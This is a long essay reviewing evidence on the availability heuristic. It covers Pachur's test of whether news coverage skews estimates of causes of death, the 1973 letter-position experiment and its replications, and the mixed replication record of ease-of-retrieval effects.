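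*Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compares film deaths listed on a crowd-sourced website with the ten leading causes of death in the United States in 2021, and reports that films strongly overrepresent suicide. The *Register-Guard*, by contrast, mentioned suicide only a tenth as often as homicide. The mix of media a person sees may therefore be less one-sided than newspapers alone, or one-sided in a different way.

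### Pachur's test

In the 1978 study, the number of deaths the newspaper reported was the best single predictor of the secondary bias in people's direct estimates. This suggested a link between coverage and error, but the evidence came from one newspaper and one set of estimates.

To find other studies that could test the link, Pachur screened 816 articles that had cited the 1978 study by April 2023 and asked subscribers to a mailing list of decision researchers for published or unpublished data. For his main analysis, a study had to cover at least 20 of the 41 causes and measure both estimates and media coverage. Only two studies besides the original did so, one by Hertwig and colleagues in Germany and one by Pachur and colleagues in Switzerland.

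He also had to decide which causes were dramatic, because the original researchers never defined the word. He relied on their remarks in the 1978 and 1979 articles, which describe dramatic causes as "sensational", "violent" or "often catastrophic". This gave him 22 dramatic causes, including homicide, floods, lightning and lung cancer, and 17 quiet ones, including diabetes, stroke, measles and accidental falls. He left suicide and deaths from pregnancy, abortion and childbirth unsorted because he found no relevant remarks about them.

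Some of those remarks described the 1978 results. Heart disease went into the quiet group because Lichtenstein and colleagues had called it a quiet killer when they listed the causes people underestimated. Drowning went into the dramatic group because Combs and Slovic had listed it among the overreported events. A difference between the groups is therefore easier to find in the original data than in anyone else's. Pachur's second measure avoided this problem. He asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic each cause was on a scale from 1 to 9, and their ratings correlated at .70 with his categories.

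The three studies measured coverage differently. For the American data, Pachur mainly used students' ratings of how often they had heard of each cause of death in the media, and he got the same result with the *Register-Guard* counts. The German researchers counted mentions in a newspaper archive. The Swiss students reported how many cases they could remember from news and entertainment, including films and novels. If anything, the Swiss method should have favoured a link between coverage and estimates, since the same students supplied both.

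To compare such different measures, Pachur converted everything to ranks:

relative rank = (rank − 1) / (number of causes − 1)

The rarest cause gets 0 and the most common gets 1. Homicide was 29th of the 41 causes by actual deaths, counting up from the rarest, so its actual rank was 28/40, or 0.70. In the average of the two groups' 1978 estimates, it was 34th, a judged rank of 33/40, or about 0.83. People placed it 0.13 too high. Diabetes had an actual rank of 0.80 and a judged rank of 0.60, so people placed it 0.20 too low. Pachur calculated the distortion in coverage the same way, using each cause's rank in the media.

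If people squeeze all their estimates towards the middle but keep them in the right order, the ranks don't change. Using ranks therefore largely removes the primary bias and leaves something closer to the secondary bias, which the argument about news is meant to explain.

Pachur then tested whether knowing how dramatic a cause is helps predict the distortion, after allowing for the cause's actual rank. The table gives the Bayes factors for an effect of drama.

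| Data | Coverage, by category | Coverage, by rating | Estimates, by category | Estimates, by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 | 28,120 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 19,907 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All three | 2,430 | 210,914 | 0.137 | 0.196 |

Newspapers favoured dramatic causes of death over quiet ones in all three countries, though the German evidence was weak when Pachur used his categories. People's estimates were biased towards dramatic causes only in the 1978 data. Taken together, the three datasets were about seven times more likely if people misjudged dramatic and quiet causes alike than if they misjudged them differently.

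Being dramatic moved a cause up by 0.256 in the media ranking, or about ten places on a list of 41. It moved a cause up by only 0.032 in people's estimates, or about one place, with a 95 percent interval from roughly one place down to four places up.

Pachur also tested directly whether estimates followed coverage. He predicted each cause's judged rank from its media rank and from its rank in social circles, again allowing for actual deaths. The Bayes factor was 119.8 for social circles and 0.17 for the media. He calls the media result strong evidence against a link, but 0.17 is only moderate evidence on the scale in his article. The 1978 data were again an exception, with media rank predicting estimates.

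News coverage was no more distorted in the 1978 data than in the later studies, so the degree of distortion can't explain why only the Oregon participants' estimates seemed to follow it.

### Why people might discount the news

The availability heuristic, as Tversky and Kahneman described it, does not obviously account for where a memory came from. A murder seen on television and a murder in the family both count as instances that come to mind. Pachur concludes that people must be doing something more sophisticated, such as discounting cases from the media because they suspect these are a poor guide to frequency.

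It would be sensible for people to judge how common causes of death are from deaths in their social circles rather than from media coverage. In all three datasets, ranks based on social circles followed the actual ranks more closely than media ranks did, with slopes of 0.92, 0.77 and 0.80 for social circles and 0.74, 0.74 and 0.48 for the media. People also didn't seem to remember dramatic deaths in their own circles disproportionately often (Bayes factors of 0.10 and 0.18), so relying on those memories would not reintroduce the media's slant toward dramatic deaths.

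People may find an uncle's death easier to remember than a news report, or they may base many of their estimates on general knowledge, such as the fact that cancer is common. Either would weaken the link between newspaper coverage and people's estimates, even if they never judged how reliable newspapers are. The data therefore don't show that anyone deliberately discounted the coverage. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary what people see and where they see it.

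### How firm the negative result is

The search also found eight datasets, from five articles, with estimates of deaths but no measure of coverage. They can be used to test whether people overestimate dramatic causes, but not whether estimates follow the news. Of the 16 Bayes factors (two for each dataset), ten were moderate evidence against such overestimation and six were inconclusive. These datasets were all American and included the Phoenix survey of adults and two online samples, so the failure to repeat the 1978 finding isn't limited to German-speaking students.

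Pooling all 11 datasets weakens the case against an effect. The Bayes factors become 0.397 by category and 0.671 by rating, both inconclusive. The estimated effect of rated drama is small, but its 95 percent interval, from 0.007 to 0.062, excludes zero. The Bayes factor can still lean slightly against an effect, because a tiny effect counts against a hypothesis that allowed for large ones. The best estimate, 0.034, is about a quarter of the effect of rated drama on coverage in the three main datasets.

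The Technical University of Munich's press release *People don't overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024) presents the wider set of studies as further confirmation and calls the old assumption debunked. That is more definite than the pooled figures support, since they are consistent with either no effect or a slight tendency to overestimate dramatic causes. They are evidence against the large, reliable bias that textbooks describe.

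Ranks could hide some of the bias. In the motor vehicle group of 1978, the homicide estimate was 8,441, and the nearest estimates were 6,675 for suicide and 9,723 for lung cancer. The homicide estimate could have been anywhere between those two figures without changing its rank. Ranks can also exaggerate small errors among the rare causes, where many death tolls are similar and a small error can move a cause several places. Pachur considered using logarithms of the numbers instead, but would have had to drop the causes with zeros in the German and Swiss data.

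The figures published in 1978 allow a comparison without ranks. Excluding smallpox and the standard, the motor vehicle group's ratios of estimate to fitted curve have a geometric mean of 1.19 for Pachur's dramatic causes and 0.65 for his quiet ones. The Oregon participants therefore overestimated dramatic causes relative to quiet ones by a factor of about 1.8. Both the ranks and the original numbers show a difference in Oregon. Later studies could have missed a smaller difference.

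Pachur used group medians and geometric means, as the 1978 researchers had, and the individual answers from 1978 are no longer available. Some people's estimates may follow the news closely while others ignore it, and a group average could hide this difference. The German and Swiss researchers also analysed individuals, and reached similar conclusions from both analyses.

### Concern, crime and social media

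Pachur says that even if the news has little effect on estimates of deaths, it may still affect how risky something feels and how much the public worries about it.

Our World in Data argues that slanted coverage affects perceptions, but most of its evidence is about worry. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 33 percent of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely got it. But worried people may seek out crime news, and people in dangerous neighbourhoods have reason both to worry and to follow such news.

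In a natural experiment in Italy, digital television arrived in different places at different times and reduced some viewers' exposure to channels that carried a lot of crime news. *News Media and Crime Perceptions* (2018), as described in *Mass Shootings, Community Mobility, and the Relocation of Economic Activity* (2025), found that those viewers became less concerned about crime. This is better evidence that news causes concern, because when digital television arrived had little to do with how anxious particular viewers were.

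Studies of perceived risk are less consistent. Pachur cites a 1986 comparison in which Americans and Hungarians differed in their perceptions of risk much as their countries' media differed in coverage. Pachur also cites a 1990s study that followed people over time and found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perceived risk. *Apocalypse now or later* (Lauriola, 2024) reported that after Russia invaded Ukraine, Italians' perceptions of the risk of nuclear war changed along with the amount and emotional tone of news coverage. Events in the war could have caused both changes, since they gave people good reason to reconsider the risk.

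News coverage may also influence beliefs about trends more than beliefs about which causes kill most. Our World in Data notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said crime had risen over the previous year, although it fell a great deal over the period. Few people can judge a national trend from deaths among people they know, so they may have little information besides the news. The surveys don't establish that the news causes these beliefs, and they don't contradict Pachur, who tested how people rank causes of death at one point in time.

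Research on social media is still limited and mostly concerns subjects other than causes of death. ScienceBlog's *Neighborhood apps increase perceptions of crime rates* describes two studies by the psychologist Adam Fetterman, in which users of apps such as Nextdoor perceived more crime in their area. The headline implies that the apps cause this, but people who already think crime is common may be more likely to install them.

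In the United States, people who follow the news several times a day are less likely than people who rarely do to overestimate how many Americans are people of colour. *Interplay between social contact and media exposure in the overestimation of racial diversity in the U.S* (2026) reports this pattern among both white respondents and people of colour, and suggests that frequent use of social media may have the opposite effect. If so, a single measure of "media coverage" could average together opposite effects. These are correlations, and education might explain some of them.

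The closest thing to a test of Pachur's idea that people take the source of a memory into account is Hecht and colleagues' finding that people give online contacts less weight than offline ones. In two British studies, a total of 270 participants judged which of two countries more British residents visit, or which of two health problems is more common. Participants also listed everyone they knew who had visited each country or had each problem, and said whether they were usually in touch with that person face to face, online or both. Everyone they listed was a personal contact, so the studies don't show how much weight people give to a stranger's death seen in a video or a news feed.

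## The letter-position study

People could commonly judge frequency by availability even if news coverage doesn't distort their estimates of deaths. Textbooks usually teach the heuristic with an experiment in which most people thought that letters such as K appear more often as the first letter of English words than as the third, when the opposite was true. *Availability Heuristic*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by Zack_M_Davis, Grognor and Vladimir_Nesov, uses the same example. Later studies found a much smaller error, which may have little to do with availability.

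### The 1973 experiment

Tversky and Kahneman told participants about a count of how often letters appear in the first and third positions of words in a typical English text, excluding words of fewer than three letters. Participants had to say whether a letter such as R was more likely to appear first or third, and then estimate the ratio of the two frequencies.

The letters were K, L, N, R and V. Of 152 participants, 105 (69 percent) judged most of the letters more common in the first position of a word than in the third, and 47 judged most of them more common in the third. For each letter, a majority chose the first position, and the median estimated ratio was two to one. In the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, all five letters were more common in the third position. They found the same bias when each person judged only one letter, and paying people for accuracy made no difference.

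Tversky and Kahneman reasoned that people more easily think of words that begin with K, such as "kitchen", than of words with K as the third letter, such as "ask". People who judge how common words are by how easily they can think of examples would therefore say that K is more often the first letter. Most participants said this.

But the experiment didn't measure how easily participants thought of words. Tversky and Kahneman considered it obvious that words beginning with K come to mind more easily, and didn't ask participants to produce any. Their assumption is reasonable, since *The Frequency and Versatility of Initial and Terminal Letters in English Words* (Solso, Juel and Rubin, 1982) cites research showing that a word's first letter helps people retrieve it. Participants might still have chosen the first position for some other reason.

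### An untypical set of letters

Tversky and Kahneman deliberately chose consonants that were more common in third place than in first. Only eight met that condition in the word count they used. They left out the rare letters X and Z, and also D, which met the condition only in three-letter words.

In 1991, Lopes and Oden pointed out that the other 12 of the 20 consonants are more common in first position. Someone who knew only that most consonants follow this pattern could sensibly answer "first" every time, and would be wrong about all five letters in the experiment without trying to recall any words.

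Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested this idea against three others. They used German and compared the first position with the second, partly because German has no one-letter words to complicate the count. Of the 13 letters they tested, all five vowels and four of the eight consonants were more common in the second position.

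They used each explanation to predict what share of a letter's appearances in the first two positions people would assign to the first.

For availability by recall, 131 students had ten seconds to write down words with a given letter in first place, and another ten seconds for words with it in second place. The prediction was

share in first place = words recalled with it first / all words recalled

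For ease of retrieval, the researchers timed 20 other students as they came up with one word of each kind:

share in first place = time for second-place word / (time for first-place word + time for second-place word)

If a student needs 2 seconds for a word that begins with the letter and 3 seconds for a word with the letter in second place, the predicted share is 3/5, or 60 percent.

Tversky and Kahneman had assumed, without testing it, that words are easier to recall by their first letter. These tasks tested that assumption for German and the second position. First letters did generally make recall easier, with typical shares averaging 59.5 percent for the number of words and 63 percent for speed. For C, A and F, though, the median student recalled as many words with the letter in second position as in first.

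The letter-class account develops Lopes and Oden's criticism. It assumes that people know only where vowels and consonants, as classes, tend to appear in words. In German, 71.6 percent of the consonants in the first two positions of a word are in the first position, compared with 27.1 percent of the vowels.

The regressed-frequencies account is the one that Hertwig and colleagues later tested on causes of death. Here it pulls people's rough knowledge of each letter toward the middle:

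share in first place = actual share − 0.7 × (actual share − 50)

The 0.7 came from a 1953 study by Attneave, in which people's estimates of letter frequencies were about 70 percent closer to the average than the true figures. Sedlmeier and colleagues applied the same pull toward the average to the other accounts, and for availability they chose the version that fit best.

In German, R is in first place 20 percent of the time, so the formula gives

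20 − 0.7 × (20 − 50) = 41 percent

People would then estimate R's share of first places at twice the real figure, even with some idea of the truth and without searching their memory for words. A researcher who tested only letters like R would conclude that people overestimate how often letters come first. But for G, which is in first place 98.9 percent of the time, the formula gives only 65 percent. Researchers need to test both kinds of letter to see that the error is a pull toward the middle.

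The table shows how closely students' estimates rose and fell with each set of predictions, expressed as effect sizes on the scale of a correlation. The letter-class account does not distinguish among consonants, so it has no entry where the list contained only consonants.

| Students and letters | Recall | Ease | Letter class | Regressed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 in Salzburg, mixed letters | .19 | .41 | .48 | .53 |
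| The same study, consonants only | .24 | .29 | – | .51 |
| 390 in Munich, one letter each | .35 | .45 | .46 | .65 |
| 77 in Salzburg who first produced words, mixed letters | .20 | .37 | .49 | .52 |
| The same study, consonants only | .32 | .34 | – | .55 |

The regressed-frequencies account fitted best each time, even when students had just spent 90 seconds per letter producing words, which should have encouraged them to judge by what they recalled. When vowels and consonants were mixed in Salzburg, it fitted only slightly better than the letter-class account, so some of its success may come from people knowing that vowels seldom begin German words. The consonant-only lists are better evidence that people know something about individual letters.

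### What the pull toward the middle cannot explain

In the regressed-frequencies account, people's estimates are pulled toward 50 percent, which can explain why they overestimate how often R comes first. But that pull can't make them think that R comes first more often than not, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's participants did.

Sedlmeier and colleagues suggested that the 1973 participants may have considered one- and two-letter words despite instructions to ignore them. This seems unlikely to explain much, because few such words contain the letters tested. The most obvious one is "no", and N is the letter people judge most accurately.

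The other possibility they raised was the unrepresentative choice of letters. This works better if the pull is toward the average for consonants. Suppose a letter is twice as common in third place as in first, so that its true share is 33 percent, and take 60 percent as the average for English consonants, as Sedlmeier and colleagues do. A 70 percent pull gives

0.3 × 33 + 0.7 × 60 = 52 percent

The answer is now above 50 percent, so it errs in the same direction as the 1973 participants, but it is well below the 67 percent they typically gave. But the same calculation for R in German gives 56 percent, and the Munich students' median estimate was below 50. None of these accounts explains both the German results and the original ones well.

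### Replications in English

There may be less error to explain than there seemed to be in 1973. Sedlmeier and colleagues describe a 1985 study in English by White, who added five consonants that are more common in first place (F, J, G, M and Q) to the original five. People judged all the added letters correctly. Of the original five, they correctly judged N, R and V to be more common in third place and were wrong only about K and L.

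Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the original task in *Many Labs 3*, a preregistered project at 20 North American universities and online. Of 3,088 participants, 1,612 (52 percent) favoured the first position for most of the letters, compared with 69 percent in 1973, and the rest favoured the third. The difference from an even split was statistically significant, but the standardised effect had fallen from 0.82 to 0.09, and only about one in seven of the separate samples showed a significant effect.

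People also still tended to be wrong about K and L. The table compares their choices with counts from *Frequency and versatility of letters in the English language* (Solso and King, 1976), which used about a million words of American text. The counts here combine four- and five-letter words. The percentages in the last column follow from the test statistics that Ebersole and colleagues published.

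| Letter | First place, running text | Third place, running text | Distinct words, first place | Distinct words, third place | Participants choosing first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3,088 | 4,316 | 142 | 83 | 59% |
| L | 12,459 | 14,553 | 346 | 488 | 56% |
| N | 4,600 | 13,223 | 148 | 539 | 45% |
| R | 6,411 | 22,866 | 291 | 583 | about 50% |
| V | 2,390 | 8,841 | 118 | 136 | about 50% |

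In running text, K and L have the closest first- and third-place counts. People were most often wrong where the true difference was smallest, as one would expect if they knew something about the letters but generally leaned toward first place. Five letters and two word lengths are too few to establish this, and R and V don't fit well, because their counts differ more than N's but people did worse on them.

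Ebersole and colleagues also asked for ratios, and reported a larger bias toward first place (an effect of 0.50). An online replication atlas records the replication of Tversky and Kahneman as successful on the basis of this result. But Ebersole and colleagues describe the ratios as the number of times a letter appears first for every ten times it appears third. On that description, the negative average score would mean that people favoured *third* place, yet they interpret it as a bias toward first place. Either the description or the interpretation must be wrong, so the participants' choices are safer evidence than the ratios.

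### The trouble with K

K, the letter Tversky and Kahneman used to introduce the problem, is an awkward example because the result depends on how words are counted. In running text, K is more common in third place because a few words such as "like", "make" and "take" appear often. If each distinct word counts once, it is more common in first place.

Tversky and Kahneman's answer was right because they asked about running text. But teachers often ask whether more English words have a given letter in first or third place, and for K the correct answer to that question is "first". In a 2008 email exchange among psychology teachers that included Mueller (2008), Jim Clark searched a word database and found 547 words beginning with K and 240 with K in third place. The other four letters were more common in third place, though V only narrowly so (817 words to 686). The exchange started because a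 teacher needed a new classroom demonstration of availability. Her old one asked students to compare causes of death, and most of them now got the answers right.

The word count behind the 1973 study was also small. Norvig's *English Letter Frequency Counts* quotes its compiler, Mark Mayzner, who took 200 words from each of 100 sources and recorded only words of three to seven letters. In Norvig's own count of 743 billion words from Google Books, words longer than seven letters make up 17 percent of running text. Tversky and Kahneman's instructions did not tell participants to ignore these longer words. The exact ratios may therefore not hold for all English text, though this doesn't show that the original answers were wrong.

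### The case for choosing misleading letters

The choice of letters is defensible. Tversky and Kahneman regarded availability as a generally good guide to frequency, and they weren't trying to measure how much people know about spelling. If a letter really is more common in first place, people who judge by how easily words come to mind will give the same answer as people who know the facts. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to use letters for which judging by ease gives the wrong answer.

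I think this would be a good defence if ease were the only thing that could lead people astray.

 

But general knowledge about consonants gives the wrong answer for the same five letters, so we can't tell from the errors whether people relied on that knowledge or on how easily words came to mind. Vowels would be a better test, because people judging by ease should still tend to say "first", while people who know where vowels usually appear should not. The study also can't measure how often people go wrong in general, because all five letters were misleading. Someone who answers "first" for every English consonant is right for 12 of the 20.

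The same caution applies to the 1978 list of causes of death, on which the rare causes were all well known.

Other word problems avoid the dispute about letters. UNSW's *The Availability Heuristic*, a university teaching page, asks how many words of four or more letters in a 2,000-word sample from a novel end in "ing", or how many end in "g". People tend to give a higher number for "ing", although every word that ends in "ing" also ends in "g". Those answers are inconsistent whatever the true counts are, and a pull toward the middle that preserved the order of the two estimates couldn't explain the reversal.

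Experimenters can also change how people interpret the ease of recall. Wänke, Schwarz and Bless did this with 28 undergraduates in *The availability heuristic revisited* (1995), and the students' frequency estimates changed as the heuristic predicts. According to the LessWrong post *availability heuristic considered ambiguous*, the task used the letter T, and students in the control condition judged T to be much more common in first place than in third. In Solso and King's counts for words of four and five letters, T is about 2.6 times as common in first place as in third. The control group's answer was therefore correct, but the experiment can still be evidence that ease of recall affects judgment.

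The 1973 letter study still clearly illustrates what the availability heuristic would predict. Together with the 2016 replication, it is evidence of a slight tendency to favour first position for five selected consonants. It doesn't establish that people are generally bad at judging how common things are, or that ease of recall caused the errors. Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with recorded lists of names is better evidence that memorable things seem more numerous, because they did count the names that listeners recalled.

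## Ease of recall against amount recalled

The experiment with recorded names couldn't show whether listeners judged by ease of retrieval or by the number of names they remembered. Most of the early research has the same problem, because whatever makes memories easier to retrieve usually makes people retrieve more of them. The psychologist Shelley Taylor pointed out in 1982 that people always judge from what comes to mind, so a heuristic that meant only this would be rather trivial. Ease of retrieval is a more specific idea. Raghubir and Menon (2005) explain that people who easily find one example infer that memory holds many.

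### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated ease of recall from amount recalled by asking some people for more examples than they could easily give. Forty women at a German university each described 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. In pretests, most people had easily produced eight or nine examples but struggled to get past ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness, insecurity and anxiety, supposedly to show whether they might like a relaxation course. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 10, with higher scores for greater assertiveness.

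A student who has listed 12 assertive acts has more evidence of her assertiveness than one who has listed 6. But she has also just found the task hard, and might conclude that an assertive person wouldn't have struggled. A second experiment gave the task to 158 students at a teachers' college and used a 9-point scale.

| Behaviour listed | Prediction if people judge by amount | Prediction if people judge by ease | First experiment | Second experiment |
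|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Higher score after 12 examples | Lower score after 12 examples | 6.3 after six, 5.2 after twelve | 5.2 after six, 4.7 after twelve |
| Unassertive | Lower score after 12 examples | Higher score after 12 examples | 5.2 after six, 6.2 after twelve | 4.7 after six, 5.3 after twelve |

All four comparisons went in the direction expected if people judge by ease of recall. In both experiments, students who had listed 12 assertive acts even rated themselves as less assertive than students who had listed 12 unassertive ones. The statistical evidence was modest. Each group had only nine or ten students, and the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance in the first experiment (p = .07) and passed it in the second (p < .02).

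People who have to find 12 examples might run out of good ones and end with weak ones. The weak examples could then make them see themselves as less assertive, even if recall didn't feel difficult. Schwarz and colleagues checked this by having two judges rate the last two examples on 40 of the lists from the second experiment. The last examples on the long lists were at least as extreme as those on the short ones.

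A request for 12 examples might also suggest that most people can provide 12, so anyone who struggles feels below average. In the second experiment, the researchers told some students that most earlier participants had found the task easy, and told others that most had found it difficult. This made no significant difference, which counts against the explanation. But the result also contradicted the researchers' prediction that the information would change how much students relied on ease.

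### Blaming the music

If people use the difficulty of recalling examples as evidence about themselves, they should stop doing so when they can attribute it to something else. In the third experiment, 78 women listened to meditation music while they listed their examples. The researchers told some that the music helps people remember times when they were assertive, and told the others that it helps people remember times when they felt insecure.

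A woman who struggled to list 12 assertive acts could blame the music if she had been told it made insecure memories easier to recall. If she had been told it made assertive memories easier to recall, her difficulty would seem even stronger evidence that she was unassertive. The table groups the average scores, on a 9-point scale, by what the women had been told about the music.

| Examples listed | Music said to bring back assertive memories | Music said to bring back insecure memories |
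|---|---|---|
| 6 assertive | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 12 assertive | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 unassertive | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 unassertive | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Schwarz and colleagues regrouped these averages by whether the music could explain how easy or hard each woman had found it to recall examples. When the music couldn't explain this, the earlier pattern returned, with an average score of 5.6 after six assertive examples and 4.5 after twelve. The pattern reversed when it could, with averages of 3.9 after six and 4.8 after twelve.

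The table shows the same result more simply. Whatever the women listed, they rated themselves as less assertive if they thought the music favoured assertive memories (an average of 3.9 compared with 5.0). This is what we would expect if they were judging by ease of retrieval, because assertive memories that come easily are little evidence of assertiveness if the music helped. But the women could also have corrected for the kind of memories the music supposedly brought up, without relying on how easy recall felt. Their ratings of the task's difficulty do little to distinguish these explanations, since those who listed 12 examples didn't find it significantly harder than those who listed 6. The experiment is good evidence that people allow for possible influences on their memory, but weaker evidence that they were using felt ease.

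The letter experiment in *The availability heuristic revisited* applied the same method to a judgment of frequency. Students gave the lowest estimates when they believed something irrelevant was helping them recall words, and the highest when they believed it was hindering them. This result has the same two explanations.

### The average effect and the missing studies

Many researchers later used the task of listing few or many examples. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 such studies from 142 papers, including dissertations and unpublished work. They separated conditions meant to reproduce the original effect from those expected to shrink or reverse it.

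In attempts to reproduce the effect, its average correlation was .25 when people judged the thing they had just recalled examples of. The number of examples requested therefore accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in judgments, which is a moderate effect by the standards of psychology.

Unpublished studies had found smaller effects than published ones, which suggests that some failures never reached print. Results from small studies vary a lot by chance, so if journals print mainly the successes, the small studies in print will show exaggerated effects. Weingarten and Hutchinson corrected for this with two methods. One filled in 88 apparently missing results and lowered the average to .16. The other extended the trend from imprecise studies to precise ones to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find. It gave .10 or .19, depending on the version, and they preferred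 .19 under the usual rule for choosing between the two. They concluded that missing studies had inflated the effect by up to a third but hadn't created it.

*Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, reanalysed the same data. It gave larger studies more weight, and the corrected effect fell to .01. The original analysis had given a lot of influence to seven results from groups of fewer than ten people. Six came from one dissertation, in which 198 children estimated how often things happened. Its author had analysed the children in small subgroups, and the meta-analysis counted these as separate results.

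Replication Index also collected a new set of published studies and took one main test from each. Of the 128 tests, 83 percent were significant. It estimated that only 8 percent would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran, based on how the results clustered just past the significance threshold. The corrected average was −.02, with a 95 percent interval from −.05 to .02.

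Even without that estimate, the success rate looks too high. Weingarten and Hutchinson calculated that a study needs about 58 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect. Outside the very largest studies, the typical group had 25 people, which gives a chance of about 45 percent.

The corrected average of zero also needs some caution, because weighting by size lets a few large studies dominate. Weingarten and Hutchinson noted that one simple weighting method gave an average of .14, which rose to .24 when they removed very large unpublished studies by Yeager and Krosnick. According to Replication Index, those studies had failed to reproduce the effect. The dispute is therefore partly about whether these failures apply to all the judgments that other researchers studied.

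### Larger tests

Several small studies had seemed to replicate the assertiveness result. Replication Index lists a 2016 experiment by Yahalom and Schul, which found a very large effect with 20 participants, and their 2013 experiment, which found a smaller effect with 130. In 2008, Caruso found the effect with 30 people but not with 55. None of the direct replications published up to 2016 had a p-value below .005, which would be odd if the effect were large and reliable.

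The crossover from the 1991 study did not replicate in larger samples. *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics* (2019) tested it and six other well-known findings on representative samples of American adults. The other six replicated, though the effects were usually weaker than in students.

In 2021, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer also failed to replicate the finding. Replication Index describes their attempt as the first preregistered replication, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans beforehand. They also ran three studies of eyewitnesses. In one, people gave few or many reasons for picking someone out as the culprit. In the other two, people listed few or many examples of having a good or bad memory. Neither task affected their confidence in their identification.

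In *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025) showed participants a slideshow that paired brand logos they had never seen with pleasant or unpleasant words. Participants then tried to recall either one of the words or several, and rated how much they liked the brand. In the first of two preregistered experiments, each logo appeared with equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant words, and the researchers asked for only one kind. People who had to recall pleasant words liked the brand considerably more than those who had to recall unpleasant ones, but the number of words they had to recall, one or four, made no significant difference.

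The table gives the effect of asking for few versus many examples in each test. The correlations, calculated from the published test statistics, show the size of each effect but not its direction.

| Test | Participants | What people judged | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics* | 1,325 | Their own assertiveness | .03 |
| Groncki and colleagues, direct replication | 661 | Their own assertiveness | .05 |
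| Groncki and colleagues, eyewitness studies | 343, 350 and 312 | Confidence in an identification | No evidence of an effect |
| Ingendahl and colleagues, first experiment | 131 | Liking for a brand | .11 |
| Ingendahl and colleagues, second experiment | 261 | Liking for a brand | .01 |

None of these effects differed significantly from zero. With 1,325 people, chance typically moves a correlation by only about .03, so the study should have detected even an effect of .10, the lowest of Weingarten and Hutchinson's corrected figures. The first brand experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

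In three of Groncki and colleagues' four studies, and in both brand experiments, people who had to produce more examples found the task harder, as intended. They evidently noticed the difficulty but either didn't use it in their judgments or used it too little for the effect to be detected.

### How much of the effect comes from felt ease

Where the effect does appear, something other than felt ease may cause it. People who have to list many assertive acts may start to think of times when they gave in. Asking people how hard the task was before asking for their judgment may also hint at the expected answer. Or ease may change the judgment indirectly, by making people more confident in what they have recalled.

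Weingarten and Hutchinson tried to separate these influences with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through a measured step (here, how easy people said the task was) and a part that doesn't. It needs three correlations:

direct part = (r(number, judgment) − r(ease, judgment) × r(number, ease)) / (1 − r(number, ease)²)

Suppose the number of examples requested correlates at .25 with the judgment and .50 with ease, and ease correlates at .30 with the judgment, with each measure scored so that the correlations are positive. The direct part of the .25 correlation is then (.25 − .15) / .75, or about .13, and the remaining .12 passes through ease.

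The real averages were close to this, at .105 for the direct part and .114 for the part through ease. Felt ease therefore accounted for about half of the effect. The other half can't come from people counting their examples, because counting would push judgments in the opposite direction.

Half may be too high, because the researchers randomly assigned how many examples people had to list, but not how easy people found it. Someone who feels very assertive may find most tasks easy, which would make ease look like a cause of the self-rating. Weingarten and Hutchinson's adjustments for such problems generally reduced the share that passed through ease. The brand experiments illustrate the problem, because people who said recall was easy gave ratings that followed the pleasant or unpleasant words more closely, yet making recall easier had no detectable effect. In the second experiment, the link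 with felt ease was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how well people remembered the words.

### Motivation, expertise and the number of examples

Researchers often explain failures by saying that people rely on ease of recall only under certain conditions. This can be a fair defence if the theory identifies those conditions in advance.

The number of examples comes closest to this. Schwarz and colleagues chose 6 and 12 because pretests had shown that recalling 6 examples was easy and recalling 12 was hard. Weingarten and Hutchinson also expected a wider gap between the short and long lists to produce a larger effect, but the size of the gap made little difference across the studies.

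Researchers have made conflicting predictions about how motivation changes the effect of ease of recall. Two articles from the late 1990s reported that people relied on ease when a topic mattered little to them, and on the content of their memories when it mattered a lot. In 2002, Tormala and colleagues argued that people who think harder also pay more attention to how easily their thoughts come, which should strengthen the effect. The meta-analysis gave each side some support. The effect was weaker when experimenters made people think more carefully, for example by asking them to be accurate, and slightly stronger when the topic involved them personally. These results are weak evidence for any theory that could have accommodated the opposite outcome.

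Researchers had expected people with firm opinions or expert knowledge to rely less on ease, and the meta-analysis found that the effect shrank or reversed among them. It counted experts as people with firm opinions, so it can't show which of the two matters. In the attempts to reproduce the original finding, the effect was weaker when people recalled things about themselves, although researchers had predicted it would be stronger.

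In conditions where researchers said they expected the effect to disappear or reverse, 83 percent of the results were at or below zero. Replication Index notes that Daniel Kahneman praised this ability to reverse the effect as proof of understanding. It would be impressive if the predictions had all come first, but researchers can write a prediction after seeing the data, and journals can select successful reversals just as they select successful replications. Weingarten and Hutchinson took the hypotheses from the papers and asked their authors to confirm them, but this can't show when anyone first thought of them.

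After finding no effect, Ingendahl and colleagues proposed their own condition for the effect. They suggested that people can think of endless arguments for or against a policy, but a brand in their experiment came with only a few words, so difficulty recalling them gave people little information about the brand. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs another experiment to test it.

### Judgments of frequency and likelihood

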